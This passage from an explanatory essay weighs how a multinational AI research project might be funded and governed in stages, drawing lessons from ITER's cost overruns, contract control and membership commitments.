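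Juijn and colleagues reply that AI talent is too scarce to disperse. They cite a study that found 55% of the top talent in the United States and Britain, and want a single hub where researchers can learn from one another. They also argue that promising research on how models work needs more computing power than a university can afford.

The argument about computing power is stronger than the one about a single hub, because researchers can run experiments remotely and many independent groups could share one data centre. Brundage proposes letting outside scientists study the most capable models through special interfaces as well as in person. Sharing a data centre would work well for studying existing models but much less well for training the most advanced ones, because each extra group with access makes theft easier.

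### A staged project with a cash budget

The members of a joint AI project could accept the European cost estimate but pay for one campus at a time. Juijn and colleagues calculate that a campus with 40,000 superchips could train models comparable to those that leading companies were developing in 2024. One campus would cost a fifth of the total, or about €6.3 billion over three years. Each member would pledge a share, and the pledges would become binding only when they covered the whole sum, which Brundage calls an assurance contract. The members would pay in cash before construction started.

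After three years, outside reviewers would compare the results with those of companies and other laboratories. The members could then pay for two more campuses, replace the chips in the first, or stop. The table compares this design with ITER's main failures.

| What went wrong at ITER | How the staged project would handle it | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Members signed when the design was about 40% complete | Buy equipment already on the market, and design each campus after the last one is running | Special secure hardware at the start |
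| The director-general did not control most contracts | One director holds the budget and places the orders | Guaranteed work for each member's companies |
| The reserve was 10%, and using it required unanimity | The director controls a reserve of 20%, about €1.3 billion in the first stage | Some of the members' control over spending |
| Congress withheld yearly payments | Members pay for a whole stage in advance | Members that cannot pay in advance |
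| The project had no planned point for comparing its design with newer technology | Outsiders review the project before each stage | Long-term security for staff |

Brundage takes seriously the danger that the project could become a large, ineffective bureaucracy. Reviews would help with this too, because they would give members regular chances to close the project, and the computers would still have some value afterward.

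This design would not have prevented all of ITER's problems. Even with a cash budget, steel would still have shrunk as the welds cooled. ITER also could not have been built in the same stages, because a fifth of a tokamak cannot hold a plasma, whereas a fifth of the chips can train a smaller model. The nearest equivalent would have been to build a smaller burning-plasma machine first, which would have taken more time and money.

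The main drawback of the staged AI project would be weaker commitment from its members. No member has left ITER since signing the treaty, partly because members spend most of their contributions at home and none of them can finish the machine alone. The staged project would remove both reasons to stay and let every government leave after three years.

The project would also start small. Its first campus would cost about $2.4 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about 33 times as much in 2025. That budget could pay for valuable alignment research and give many outside scientists access to powerful computers, but it would not put the project ahead of the companies unless they joined it. Governments that wanted it to build the world's most capable AI would have to commit far more money before the first review could show whether the project worked.
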